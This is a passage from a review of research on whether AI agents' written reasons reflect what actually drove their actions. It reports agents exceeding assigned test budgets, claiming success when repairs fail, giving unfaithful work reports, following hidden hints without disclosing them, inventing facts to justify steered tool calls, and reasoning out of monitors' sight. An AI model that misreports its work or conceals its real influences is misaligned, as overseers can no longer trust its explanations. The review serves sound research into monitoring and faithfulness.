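| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

(The agents treated the budgets loosely. Claude Code launched more than six test runs per task on a budget of one, so the middle columns are not a clean test of limited feedback.)

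Free execution raised the commercial agents' repair rate by only 1.25 points on average, and none of the six differences between the first and last columns is statistically significant. This doesn't prove that test output had no effect, because with 100 tasks per comparison, Lin and colleagues could formally rule out a difference of more than 5 points in only one of the six comparisons. Claude Code repaired 67 of the Verified tasks under free execution and 63 when they blocked test commands in its software instead of relying on the prompt.

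Withholding the test runs still gives much better evidence than the order of events in a log, because the agent starts from the same task with and without them. Anything else that would have led to the same edit, such as a detailed problem report, is present in both cases.

However, the experiment measured whether the repair worked, and an agent can repair the same fault in different ways. Claude Code produced identical patches with and without test runs in only 24% of tasks, and Codex in 1%. Test output may have caused many of the differences between patches, but so may ordinary randomness, and Lin and colleagues did not report how much two runs under the same condition differ. Withholding every test run for a whole task also does not show how one exception trace affected one edit.

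They looked more closely at whether error output leads an agent to the right file. They called the output of a run before the first edit actionable if it helped locate the fault, for example with a file path, a line number or an exception trace pointing to the faulty code. Output was not actionable if the run failed for an unrelated reason, such as a missing module, or if it gave no hint of the location, such as a message that all tests passed. Among the tasks that Claude Code solved both with and without test runs, 80 of its 164 runs before the first edit (48.8%) gave actionable output.

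Claude Code solved all 46 tasks with such output, both with test runs and without them, which is hard to do without editing the right file. It edited a correct file 93.5% of the time with test runs and 95.7% without, but these rates had little room to differ, so they are weak evidence that the traces did not guide it to the file. The tasks it failed both ways make a fairer comparison. In those, it edited a correct file 85.7% of the time with test runs and 84.5% without.

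Test runs seem to have hurt OpenCode. In tasks it failed both with and without them, it edited a correct file 54.1% of the time without test runs and 32.6% with them. Lin and colleagues suggest that test output took up too much of the small model's limited context. If so, the output strongly influenced which files OpenCode edited without giving it a good reason to edit them.

Passing tests can also be a poor reason to stop. Codex ran tests after its first edit in 52 of the tasks it failed both ways, and its own tests passed at least once in all 52. The same happened in 65 of 80 tasks for Claude Code. An agent may therefore correctly report that it stopped because its tests passed, even though its repair is wrong.

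### Finding faults without running the program

In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) studied only the first step of a repair, finding the faulty line. They planted 610 single-line faults in short Python solutions to programming puzzles, and made 3,022 altered versions through changes such as renaming variables and restructuring loops. The agent received the puzzle's description and the faulty program, but no failing test. In one setting it could only read. In another it could also run the program with small scripts or step through it in a debugger, which pauses the program to let the user inspect its state. In the last, the prompt told it to use these tools before answering.

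The agents used two OpenAI models, Sol 6.1 and Luna 6, and the open-weight Qwen 3.8. On the altered programs they found this share of the faults:

| Model | No tools | Optional tools | Encouraged tools | Runs that used a tool when optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.6% |

Sol 6.1 nearly always ran the program when it could, but it nearly always named the same statement it would have named without running anything. If it had cited the program's output as its reason, it would have been citing a signal that supported its answer but almost never changed it.

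Luna 6 used a tool in only about one run in eight, but its accuracy rose by 1.5 points. If the whole gain came from those runs, the tool output corrected a wrong answer in roughly 12% of them. Qwen 3.8 ran more scripts on the programs where tools helped it most, which suggests that its tool use depended partly on whether reading was enough. All three models usually chose scripts over the debugger, which they opened in at most 6.2% of runs when given the choice.

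The puzzles make this an easy test because the original programs are mostly under 25 lines long and come with a precise description of what they should do. An agent working on a real project may not know which file to read. Like Lin and colleagues, Daxerer and colleagues measured the agents' behaviour, not whether the agents described it faithfully.

### What agents write between a result and an action

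Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, studied what agents write in 120 logs, 40 each from RepairAgent, OpenHands and AutoCodeRover. They split every step into a thought, an action and a result, then labelled by hand how each thought fitted the action after it, and how each result fitted the next thought and the next action.

| | RepairAgent | OpenHands | AutoCodeRover |
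|---|---|---|---|
| Action fits the thought before it | 98.6% | 96.8% | 96.3% |
| Result has no influence on the next thought | 3.4% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Agent misreads the result in its next thought | 3.4% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Result has no influence on the next action | 5.6% | 5.1% | 25.8% |

The agents nearly always did what they had just written they would do. But a thought such as "I need to inspect usages of foo" matches a subsequent search for `foo` without including any reason for it. The first row therefore measures whether agents carry out their stated intentions, and an agent could score 100% even if every reason it gave was wrong.

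The mismatches were rare but could waste many steps. In one run, RepairAgent already had a plausible fix, set out to refine it and submitted an empty fix instead. It then continued until step 38, although the correct patch had been available at step 6. Twelve of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs contained a mismatch, compared with one of its 10 successful runs. Failed runs were also longer (40 steps on average, compared with 22), so they had more chances to contain one.

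"Influence" in the table is a reader's judgement. Bouzenia and Pradel label a result as triggering when it seems to prompt the next action directly, such as when a successful fix leads the agent to end the task. Nobody tested these labels by changing the result, and the same is true of the sentences that annotators marked for Qian and colleagues. Bouzenia and Pradel state that their analysis does not establish causes.

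*RFEval* (2026) comes closest to measuring faithfulness, though it tests models that answer a single question, not agents. It inserts a flawed premise into a model's reasoning and checks whether the model's position stays consistent from reasoning to explanation to answer. On programming tasks, even before any premise was inserted, 53% of the inconsistencies occurred between the explanation and the final code. On mathematical tasks, only 11% occurred between the explanation and the answer. In 22.2% of the programming cases where the inserted premise changed the model's position, it changed the reasoning but not the code. This should worry a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation instead of its patch, since the patch can differ from what the explanation describes.

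A false statement in an agent's reasoning can still be the real cause of its mistake. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examines the reasoning in 400 runs by four open-weight models. In one run, the agent claimed that the code already handled every email field in a numbered series. The code handled only the first two, and the agent submitted an incorrect patch. If the false belief led to the patch, the reasoning accurately reported why the agent acted, even though the belief was wrong.

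False claims about finished work are a different problem. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) starts from cases where a user challenged a claim in an agent's report and the agent then admitted it was inaccurate or unsupported. A reader can use the log to check a claim such as "I ran all the tests", but not a claim about why the agent changed a file.

### What requests leave out

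In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) classified the gaps in 112 SWE-bench problem reports that experts had rated as badly underspecified. A single report can have several gaps.

| Missing information | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Error information, such as an exception trace | 65% |
| Implementation details | 37% |
| Expected behaviour | 33% |
| External references, such as documentation | 15% |
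| Steps to reproduce the problem | 12% |
| Version or environment | 3% |

(The paper's later discussion swaps the figures for error information and expected behaviour.)

The most common missing requirement is therefore an error message. To estimate how much each kind of information matters, Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite reports with one to three kinds removed, then gave 700 of the rewritten reports to an agent built on a 36-billion-parameter model. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. The presence of error information best predicted success, but the estimates for the different kinds overlap too much to rank them firmly.

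This result seems to conflict with that of Lin and colleagues, whose agents hardly needed test output. But their agents had the original problem reports, which may already have contained the error or described it well enough to make test output redundant. An error message may matter much more when the report omits the error.

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary users write far less than people who report problems to open-source projects. Of 718 opening requests to coding agents, 88% contained only a statement of the problem or requested feature, sometimes with minor details such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the problems in two versions of SWE-bench contained so little.

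Kim and colleagues then removed information from bug reports one kind at a time, always keeping the description of the failure. Removing the reproduction steps, environment details and miscellaneous details together lowered the success rate of four models by an average of 1.8 points. Removing the desired behaviour as well lowered it by another 8.0 points, and the drop was significant for every model. This experiment reverses the test of supplying a missing sentence, and it measures whether the model produces a working repair instead of whether it asks a question.

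The gap clearly changed what the agents produced, but the evidence that they noticed it is much weaker. Six of seven models took more steps when they worked from realistic, sparse requests instead of the original reports, but the average increase was only 1.8%. The agents had no user to ask, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have asked. Kim and colleagues also did not examine how the agents explained their choices.

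### Asking because the prompt says so

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 100 tasks based on freelance software jobs, each worth at least $4,000 to the original freelancer. The agent starts with an incomplete request and questions a simulated client, another model that has the full requirements. It then builds the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models, passing all the tests on 67% of tasks, and GLM-5.3 Flash did worst with 39%.

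Two models also worked without a client, and with the full requirements from the start:

| | No client | After asking | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The answers had a large effect on the software, and asking recovered between half and two-thirds of the loss caused by the missing requirements. The agents may have understood the job despite the low scores in the first column, because the tests depend on details that a sensible agent could easily guess wrong, such as how to start the program and what format its output takes.

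Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, tested agents' clarifying questions on a smaller scale. They made each of 750 short programming problems unclear in three ways: by removing the goal, by removing necessary conditions, or by replacing a precise term with a vague one, such as "sort" with "organize". A scripted user answered questions that contained the right keywords and otherwise told the agent to follow standard practice. In a sample of 200 exchanges, the script's assessment of the question matched a language model's 96.5% of the time.

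Over several turns, the best of the 11 agents, GPT5-Coder, recovered 95.1% of the missing conditions, and the worst, CodeLlama-70B, recovered 38.5%. ClarEval also measures the average number of turns an agent takes to recover a condition, and GPT5-Coder was the quickest at 1.49. This average excludes conditions the agent never recovers, so CodeLlama-70B looks nearly as efficient at 1.60 turns, even though it missed most of what it should have asked about.

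An agent can ask fewer questions without solving fewer tasks. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask for information that users could provide and that was likely to affect the repair. With this model's questions, an agent solved just under 37% of underspecified tasks, about the same as with GPT-5's questions, but it needed an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

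In all three studies, however, the researchers told the models to ask. ClarEval's prompt tells the agent to ask when something is unclear and not to guess, and SWE-Clar's instructions require it to settle critical details with the client. If such an agent says that it asked because a requirement was missing, the instruction may have been enough to make it ask something. To separate the two, a tester would vary both the gap and the instruction. The table extends the earlier export example with invented numbers:

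| Runs in which the agent asks a question | Rule for missing addresses absent | Rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to ask | 14 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Instruction to ask before starting | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The gap accounts for most of the questions when the agent doesn't have the instruction. With the instruction, the agent nearly always asks, so filling the gap makes little difference to how often it does. But the gap may still determine what the agent asks about. If it asks about missing addresses in 18 runs when the rule for handling them is absent and in none when that rule is present, then the instruction led it to ask a question and the gap determined which one.

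The content of a question is therefore useful evidence of whether an agent detected a gap, even when the prompt demands a question. In ClarEval's example about organizing a list, GPT5-Coder asked whether "organize" meant sorting and, if so, in which order. It could hardly have asked that without detecting the ambiguity. Other agents asked whether the user could provide more details, which an agent could ask about any request, even one with no gap. Vijayvargiya and colleagues separately counted redundant questions, which ask for information already in the report and so can't have come from a real gap either.

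### Guessing without saying so

An agent that doesn't ask about a missing requirement may have overlooked it, or may have noticed it and guessed, and either can lead to the same code. Told to organize a list, CodeLlama-70B sorted it in ascending order without mentioning any other possibility. Li, Wu and Chang call this assumptive generation, and it was the most common failure when agents had only one turn. In another kind of failure, the agent wrote that it would assume the data was sorted. That agent had at least noticed that it was making a choice, and a user who read its reply could correct the assumption.

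Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, searched agents' complete logs for signs that the agents had noticed unstated requirements. For 163 real programming tasks, they listed the requirements that the request left implicit, an average of 4.5 per task. For example, one request described a bug in which importing a file with tab-separated values removed spaces that should be kept. The request did not mention that the import of comma-separated files had to stay the same. A language model then judged whether each agent's log covered each requirement. Its decisions matched those of human judges in 96% of a sample of 50.

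The agents' logs covered only some of the implicit requirements. Codex's logs, for example, covered 42% of those about how to structure and name the code. Across 18 combinations of agent and model, failure to work out the requirements was the main cause of failure in 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, and it was the most common cause for most combinations. But a requirement's absence from a log is weak evidence that the agent missed it. The model may have followed the right convention without writing about it, or considered the problem in reasoning that the software didn't save. Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether the requirements influenced the agents' edits.

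Asking the agent directly is also a problem, because an agent asked about missing addresses learns from the question that addresses can be missing. SWE-Clar avoids part of this problem by copying the context after the conversation with the client. One copy writes the software and the other answers questions about the requirements, so the questions can't help with the software. However, the second copy's answers show what the model can work out when someone points to a requirement, rather than what the first copy considered while programming.

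The models' descriptions of individual requirements often disagreed with the software they built. The software passed the tests for a requirement in 86.3% to 91.3% of cases when the model had described that requirement correctly, and still passed in 33.9% to 68.4%, depending on the model, when the description was wrong. The descriptions are informative, but a wrong one is poor evidence that the software is wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues compared the descriptions with the software, and did not prompt the models to explain why they had built it that way.

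## Hidden influences and choices made before the reasoning

Outside programming, researchers have tested more directly whether models' stated reasons match what influenced them. A model may leave out a signal that affected its choice, or make the choice before it writes the reasoning that supposedly led to it.

### Hints that go unmentioned

In the usual experiment, researchers plant a signal in the input and check whether the model mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) showed that models could follow a hidden cue and then explain their answers without mentioning it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that newer models trained to reason at length before answering often left misleading hints out of their explanations too.

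Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, asked three small open models multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and then with a hint at each possible answer in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer that appeared to be the model's own, or a tag in the formatting that marked one option as correct. They sorted nearly all the responses into three groups, which the table illustrates for a hint at answer B:

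| Group | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | A | B |
| Resistant | A | A |
| Aligned | B | B |

Someone who sees only the run with the hint can tell when the model resisted it, because the answer differs from the hint. But a motivated answer looks the same as an aligned one, since in both cases the model answers B and may write a sensible argument for it. A reader of the export agent's log has the same difficulty.

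Each label depends on one answer with the hint and one without it, and even a trivial change to a question can alter a model's answer. However, the models rarely switched to an option that the hint had not suggested, so the hints probably caused most of the switches. The models followed hints more often on common-sense questions than on algebra problems, presumably because they could calculate the algebra answers. If agents behave similarly, hidden influences matter most where the task leaves room for choice, such as which of two suitable files to edit.

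### Agents in shops

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a simulated online shop. Each agent had two product pages open and had to put the better product in the cart. Software between the agent and the shop inserted a sentence under one product's title, for example that it was a best seller or the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site. Such a sentence is a nudge, which steers a choice without removing any options. The researchers ran the same pairs with no nudge, with the first product nudged, and with the second product nudged. They ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models.

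The table gives results for four of the models on pairs with the same rating and price. The figures are changes in the probability of choosing a product, in percentage points.

| Model | Effect of the nudge | Effect of being viewed first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +62.1 | −39.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +55.9 | −23.5 |
| GPT-5 | +53.3 | −5.1 (not significant) |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.0 | +92.7 |

Thirty people chose between pairs of products whose ratings and prices could differ, and the nudge shifted their choices by 9.9 points. On the same pairs, it shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 37.2.

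A large nudge effect can be consistent with good judgement. If two products have the same rating and price, a reviewer's recommendation is a fair reason to prefer one of them, and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is a better one. The order in which the agent viewed the pages isn't a reason to prefer either product, and is similar to the folder listing that happened to show the export file first.

Cherep and colleagues had GPT-4o read the agents' thoughts and notes and record whether they mentioned the price, the rating, the nudge or anything else, and which of these had decided the choice. Overall, what the agents mentioned matched the measured effects well. Cherep and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. It does not compare mention with influence trial by trial, so it can't show how often an agent failed to mention a nudge that had changed its choice.

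An agent's mention of a nudge in this experiment is also weak evidence that it cited the nudge as a reason, because the prompt told agents to record all the useful information on each page in case they didn't see it again. In one example, before opening the other page, an agent noted that a product could not be returned. Remarks about viewing order, on the other hand, would have been counted only as "other", because GPT-4o had no separate category for them.

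Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, measured what agents chose but not whether they mentioned the nudge. The agents used a web browser to shop in a simulated grocery shop, choosing one of two products in each of six categories. In one condition, the shop nudged them by preselecting one of the products. In another, it labelled that product as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers ran 3,600 agents on six models, half with reasoning off and half with it set to high. The table shows how often the agents chose the target product, which was the nudged one wherever there was a nudge.

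| | No nudge | Product already selected | Satisfaction label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | about 50% | 92% | 96% |
| High reasoning | about 50% | 86% | 98% |

Reasoning made agents somewhat less likely to keep the selected product and slightly more likely to follow the label. Halimeh and colleagues explain this with a psychological theory that some nudges act on automatic thinking and others on reflection. A simpler explanation may be that customer satisfaction is a reason to choose a product and a ticked box is not, so an agent that compares reasons should give more weight to the label and less to the box.

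The change was much larger in Gemini 3.5 Flash than on average. It kept the selected product 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it, which is the rate expected by chance. For this model, reasoning seems to have removed the default's influence entirely. The reasoning therefore affected the model's choices, whatever it said about them.

### Finding an unmentioned hint inside the model

A model's internal state may reveal a hint that the model doesn't mention. As a model processes text, each layer of its network represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the model will follow a hint. Probing requires access to the activations, so outsiders can probe open models but not models they can reach only through a company's servers.

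Mirtaheri and Belkin set aside the responses that mentioned the hint and trained probes on the rest. One set used the activations at the end of the reasoning to distinguish motivated answers from aligned ones. For comparison, GPT-5 nano read the question, hint, reasoning and answer, and judged whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. These probes did better than GPT-5 nano, by a wide margin for the Qwen and Gemma models and a smaller one for Llama. Probes that used only activations from before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano did with the full text.

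The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they had learned from thousands of labelled examples of the same kinds of hint. GPT-5 nano is a small general-purpose model, and a stronger one might have noticed more. The early probes were also far from reliable, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82 when separating motivated answers from all others, including resistant ones. The AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

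Other probes were used to predict which answer the hint had suggested. In one test on Qwen, a probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, dropped in the middle to near the 25% expected from guessing, and was 95% near the end. The model may have returned to the hint as it approached its answer. But for Qwen and Gemma, probes could recover the hint at the end even when the model had not followed it, so information can be present in the activations without determining the answer.

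### Predicting a tool call before the reasoning

The early probes suggest that a model may lean towards an answer before it writes any reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for the same thing in an agent's basic decision of whether to call a tool. They used linear probes, which multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability:

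$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights and $\hat{y}$ the predicted probability of a tool call. Because the calculation is simple, a good prediction means the information was easy to read off the activations. A more complicated probe might itself perform some of the computation attributed to the model.

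They tested two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks: When2Call and one they assembled from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Just before the first token of reasoning, the best probes had an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. Their accuracy dropped early in the reasoning and was nearly perfect by the end. The early prediction matched the final one more than 80% of the time.

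That leaves up to a fifth of cases in which the prediction changed, perhaps because the reasoning changed the choice or because the early probe was wrong. The early probe may also have detected something other than a choice. The BFCL benchmark mixes simple requests that an available tool can handle with requests that no available tool fits. Once the model has read the request, its activations probably represent whether a suitable tool exists. A probe that detected only this would predict most tool calls correctly, even if the model had not yet chosen anything.

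Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found that early prediction works best when the model hardly needs to reason. They gave five models without special reasoning training four kinds of yes-or-no question. The results for the largest, Gemma 2 9B, show the pattern:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC of the early probe |
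|---|---|---|---|
| Spot an anachronism | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judge social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judge whether a sports statement is plausible | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Check a logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

For the other four models, the early probes did worse on logical deduction, with AUCs between 0.69 and 0.78, which suggests the models often worked out those answers while reasoning. An agent may likewise choose an obvious edit at once but need to reason to find a fault that spans several files, though none of these studies tested this.

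A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't act on. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained probes to predict whether a model would get a task wrong without a tool, rather than whether it would call one. The probes' AUC was between 0.89 and 0.96 for six models. Yet the models called tools far more often than they needed to. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which models can solve unaided.

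### Steering the choice

To test whether a model uses what a probe detects, researchers can change the activations while the model runs, which they call steering. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations that preceded tool calls, $\mu_+$, and those that preceded responses without a call, $\mu_-$. They then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations $h$:

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v.$$

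A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards a tool call, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes it away from one. The table shows how many choices changed at the greatest strength, with each number based on 100 examples.

| Model and benchmark | No call became a call | Call became no call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
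| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

As a control, they steered with a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task. This changed no choices, so the effect was specific to the direction associated with tool calls.

This doesn't establish that the choice was complete before the reasoning began. The software added the vector while the model read the request and again at every token it wrote, including the reasoning and the final action. Steering might therefore have changed the choice by changing the reasoning.

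A comparison within the study gives some support to that possibility. Qwen3-4B can also respond without reasoning, and in that mode steering changed only 18% to 29% of its choices, compared with 26% to 62% when it reasoned. If the reasoning played no part, steering should have worked about as well without it. (The vector may also just suit one mode better than the other.)

The reasoning that accompanied the changed choices is the more worrying result for anyone who relies on a model's justifications. Two judge models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered response with the original. They agreed on how to classify 161 of the responses in which steering had produced a tool call. In 108 of these, the model invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call. In another 48, it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it for a weak reason.

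In one example, a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the one available tool could only set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play the song. With steering, it reasoned that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, since the only function was for volume.

When steering prevented a tool call, the reasoning more often showed hesitation or inconsistency. In 61 of the 88 responses on which the judges agreed, the model hedged much more than it did without steering, or argued first for one action and then for another. For example, when a user asked for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, the unsteered model called the search tool immediately. The steered model expressed doubt about whether the tool needed a state as well as a city, then requested more details from the user.

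A reader of that log would probably conclude that a missing requirement had triggered the question. The user had left out the state, but the unsteered model searched despite the same omission. The model cited the gap as a reason to ask only after the researchers had steered it away from calling the tool. This example shows that a model can use a real gap to justify a question it would not otherwise have asked. Ordinary agents aren't steered in this way, so we can't infer from the example how often they cite such gaps misleadingly.

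Cox and colleagues saw similar fabrications when they steered answers to yes-or-no questions. One model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player, then answered that a statement about him was plausible. In other responses, the stated facts were true but the answer did not follow from them. Cox and colleagues take these responses as evidence that steering can change the answer without going through the written reasoning. However, they also steered the tokens of the answer itself, which they acknowledge may have influenced the answer directly.

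Their results may not carry over to models trained specifically for reasoning. Steering rarely changed the answer in the one such model they tried. Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with two others, so neither result is likely to hold for reasoning models in general.

### Changing the written reasoning

Altering the reasoning text tests more directly whether the reasoning matters. When Cox and colleagues replaced it with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models could usually reach the same answer without their reasoning. But when the researchers substituted reasoning that contained a mistake and implied the opposite answer, the models often followed it. On the anachronism questions, this changed more than half of every model's answers, even though reasoning had done little to improve accuracy there.

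An early choice is therefore not necessarily final. The original reasoning may have made no difference because it agreed with the answer the model was already going to give, while different reasoning in its place would have changed the result. The same problem arises when two signals are each enough to trigger the action.

Sun and colleagues show that even one sentence can affect an agent's choice. Their software used the probe to decide whether a tool was necessary, then began the model's response with a matching sentence, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool," and let the model continue. Across six models, this cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7 points. The sentence only partly influenced the Llama models, but it led the Qwen models to act on information they had largely failed to use.

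In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the first step in the reasoning of a GPT-4o-based agent as it answered questions, then let the agent continue from there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how similar the new answer was to the original. Khanzadeh counted the reasoning as unfaithful if the answer stayed nearly the same, which happened for 92% of general knowledge questions, 96% of science questions and 20% of math questions.

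Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning on factual questions was mostly theatre. But the agent wrote all the later steps anew, and Khanzadeh observes that it often noticed the contradiction and returned to its original view. In one case, the software inserted a denial that humans cause global warming, and the agent still gave almost the same answer as before. If the agent corrected the denial in its next step, that correction may well have produced the answer, so the similarity doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect. Macar and colleagues avoided this problem by resampling until the deleted idea no longer reappeared.

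The size of the study is also unclear. The paper describes a set of 500 questions, but elsewhere it describes an audit of 30 pieces of reasoning that found 76.7% unfaithful. The three rates above can't all come from those 30, because they would require at least 40 cases. The contrast between factual and mathematical questions is still believable, since it matches Cox and colleagues' finding that reasoning matters most where the model has something to work out.

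### What an early choice leaves open

Suppose a probe predicts the export agent's edit before the agent writes a word about it, and the agent then cites the exception trace. The early prediction doesn't show that the agent made up this explanation afterwards, because the trace was already in the context when the probe made its prediction. If the trace triggered the edit immediately, we would expect an early prediction.

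To find out, a tester would replace the trace with a different test result and repeat both measurements. The table shows two possible outcomes, with invented numbers:

| | Early probability of the edit, from the probe | Runs with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Original context | 92% | 18 of 20 |
| Trace replaced, outcome 1 | 25% | 5 of 20 |
| Trace replaced, outcome 2 | 91% | 17 of 20 |

In outcome 1, the trace triggered the edit, and the choice still formed before the reasoning. The agent's citation of the trace is faithful because the trace influenced the edit. The reasoning around the citation may have contributed nothing, but a justification can correctly describe an action's cause without being that cause. In outcome 2, the agent did not need the trace because something else in the context, such as the user's report, was enough. The probe's reading in the original context is the same in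 both cases, so that reading can't be used to distinguish them.

Reasoning can also affect an action without naming the signal that triggered it. In the hint experiment by Macar and colleagues, reasoning that never mentioned the hint still pushed the model towards the hinted answer after they had removed the hint. That reasoning helped cause the answer, but it was unfaithful because it left out the hint. Changing the reasoning tests only whether it affected the action, so checking whether it names the right trigger requires a separate experiment that changes the signal.

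In long runs, it is harder to tell whether a choice was made before the reasoning. The probe studies of tool calls looked at the reasoning before a single response, but an agent on its thirtieth step has its earlier thoughts in its context. If it decided at step 28 to edit the export file after the next test, a probe would predict the edit before the reasoning at step 30. The choice would come before that step's reasoning, but the reasoning at step 28 would have produced it. A tester would have to change the earlier reasoning as well to see whether it mattered.

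### Reasoning that models don't write down

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Such an agent can still explain its action, but a reviewer has less text written before the action to check the explanation against. Removal tests still work because they don't depend on that text.

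Researchers are also trying to translate models' internal activity into readable text. Jack Lindsey, in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), describes this as a tractable problem, unlike a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Anthropic already runs some monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A translation might reveal a possible trigger that the agent never mentioned, such as a hint or a file's position in a list. But probes could recover the hint even from models that had not followed it. Similarly, a translation could correctly report that the exception trace was represented in the model at the moment of the edit, and the agent might still have made the same edit without it.

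## Bringing stated reasons closer to the real causes

A developer who wants an agent to state the real triggers of its actions can train the model to write explanations that match what influenced it. The developer can also change how the agent chooses, by building the software so that an action has to follow from the evidence the agent has written down.

### Rewarding an explanation for matching the choice

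Cheah and colleagues turn the comparison of influence and mention into a training signal. They insert a word or phrase into a question, then record whether the model's answer changes and whether its explanation mentions the insertion. In their example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. It might answer that Jordan wanted to be helpful, but switch to "to take credit" when the text says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. An explanation of the new answer should then mention the secrecy. If $I$ is 1 when the answer changes and $M$ is 1 when the explanation mentions the insertion, the reward is

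$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M = I \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model earns as much for leaving out an insertion that made no difference as for mentioning one that did.

Supervised training, in which a model learns from correct examples, taught two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The insertions were random words or hints, such as a remark that a teacher believes the answer is A. For random words, the correlation between the models' replies and the truth rose from −0.01 to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But when the same models explained their answers freely, they didn't mention the influences they had learned to detect, and often wrote that the word had not affected the decision.

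Reinforcement learning, which samples many explanations and makes the rewarded ones more likely, did teach disclosure. Phi, the correlation between influence and mention, rose from near zero to these values:

| | Random words | Hints |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.536 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.404 | 0.607 |

On question sets that were not part of the training, phi reached up to 0.691. (The paper gives exactly the same three figures, 0.664, 0.607 and 0.691, for the detection of hints after supervised training, so one set may be a copying error. The figures for random words don't have this problem.)

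Training on one kind of insertion hardly helped the models with the other. Llama reached a phi of 0.178 on hints after training on random words, but training on hints did not help it with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. An agent that has learned to admit when a user's opinion swayed it may therefore still fail to mention when the order of files in a folder listing did.

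A model can often earn a reward without learning what its developers intended. For example, if most insertions didn't affect the answer, a model could do well by never mentioning any. Cheah and colleagues balanced the data so that half of the insertions changed the answer. A model that always or never mentioned them would then earn the reward half the time and have a phi of zero. The researchers also checked whether the models copied large parts of the question to guarantee a mention, and found no significant increase in copying. The explanations did get shorter, especially when they left out the insertion. A shorter explanation is less likely to mention an insertion wrongly, but it also gives the reader less information.

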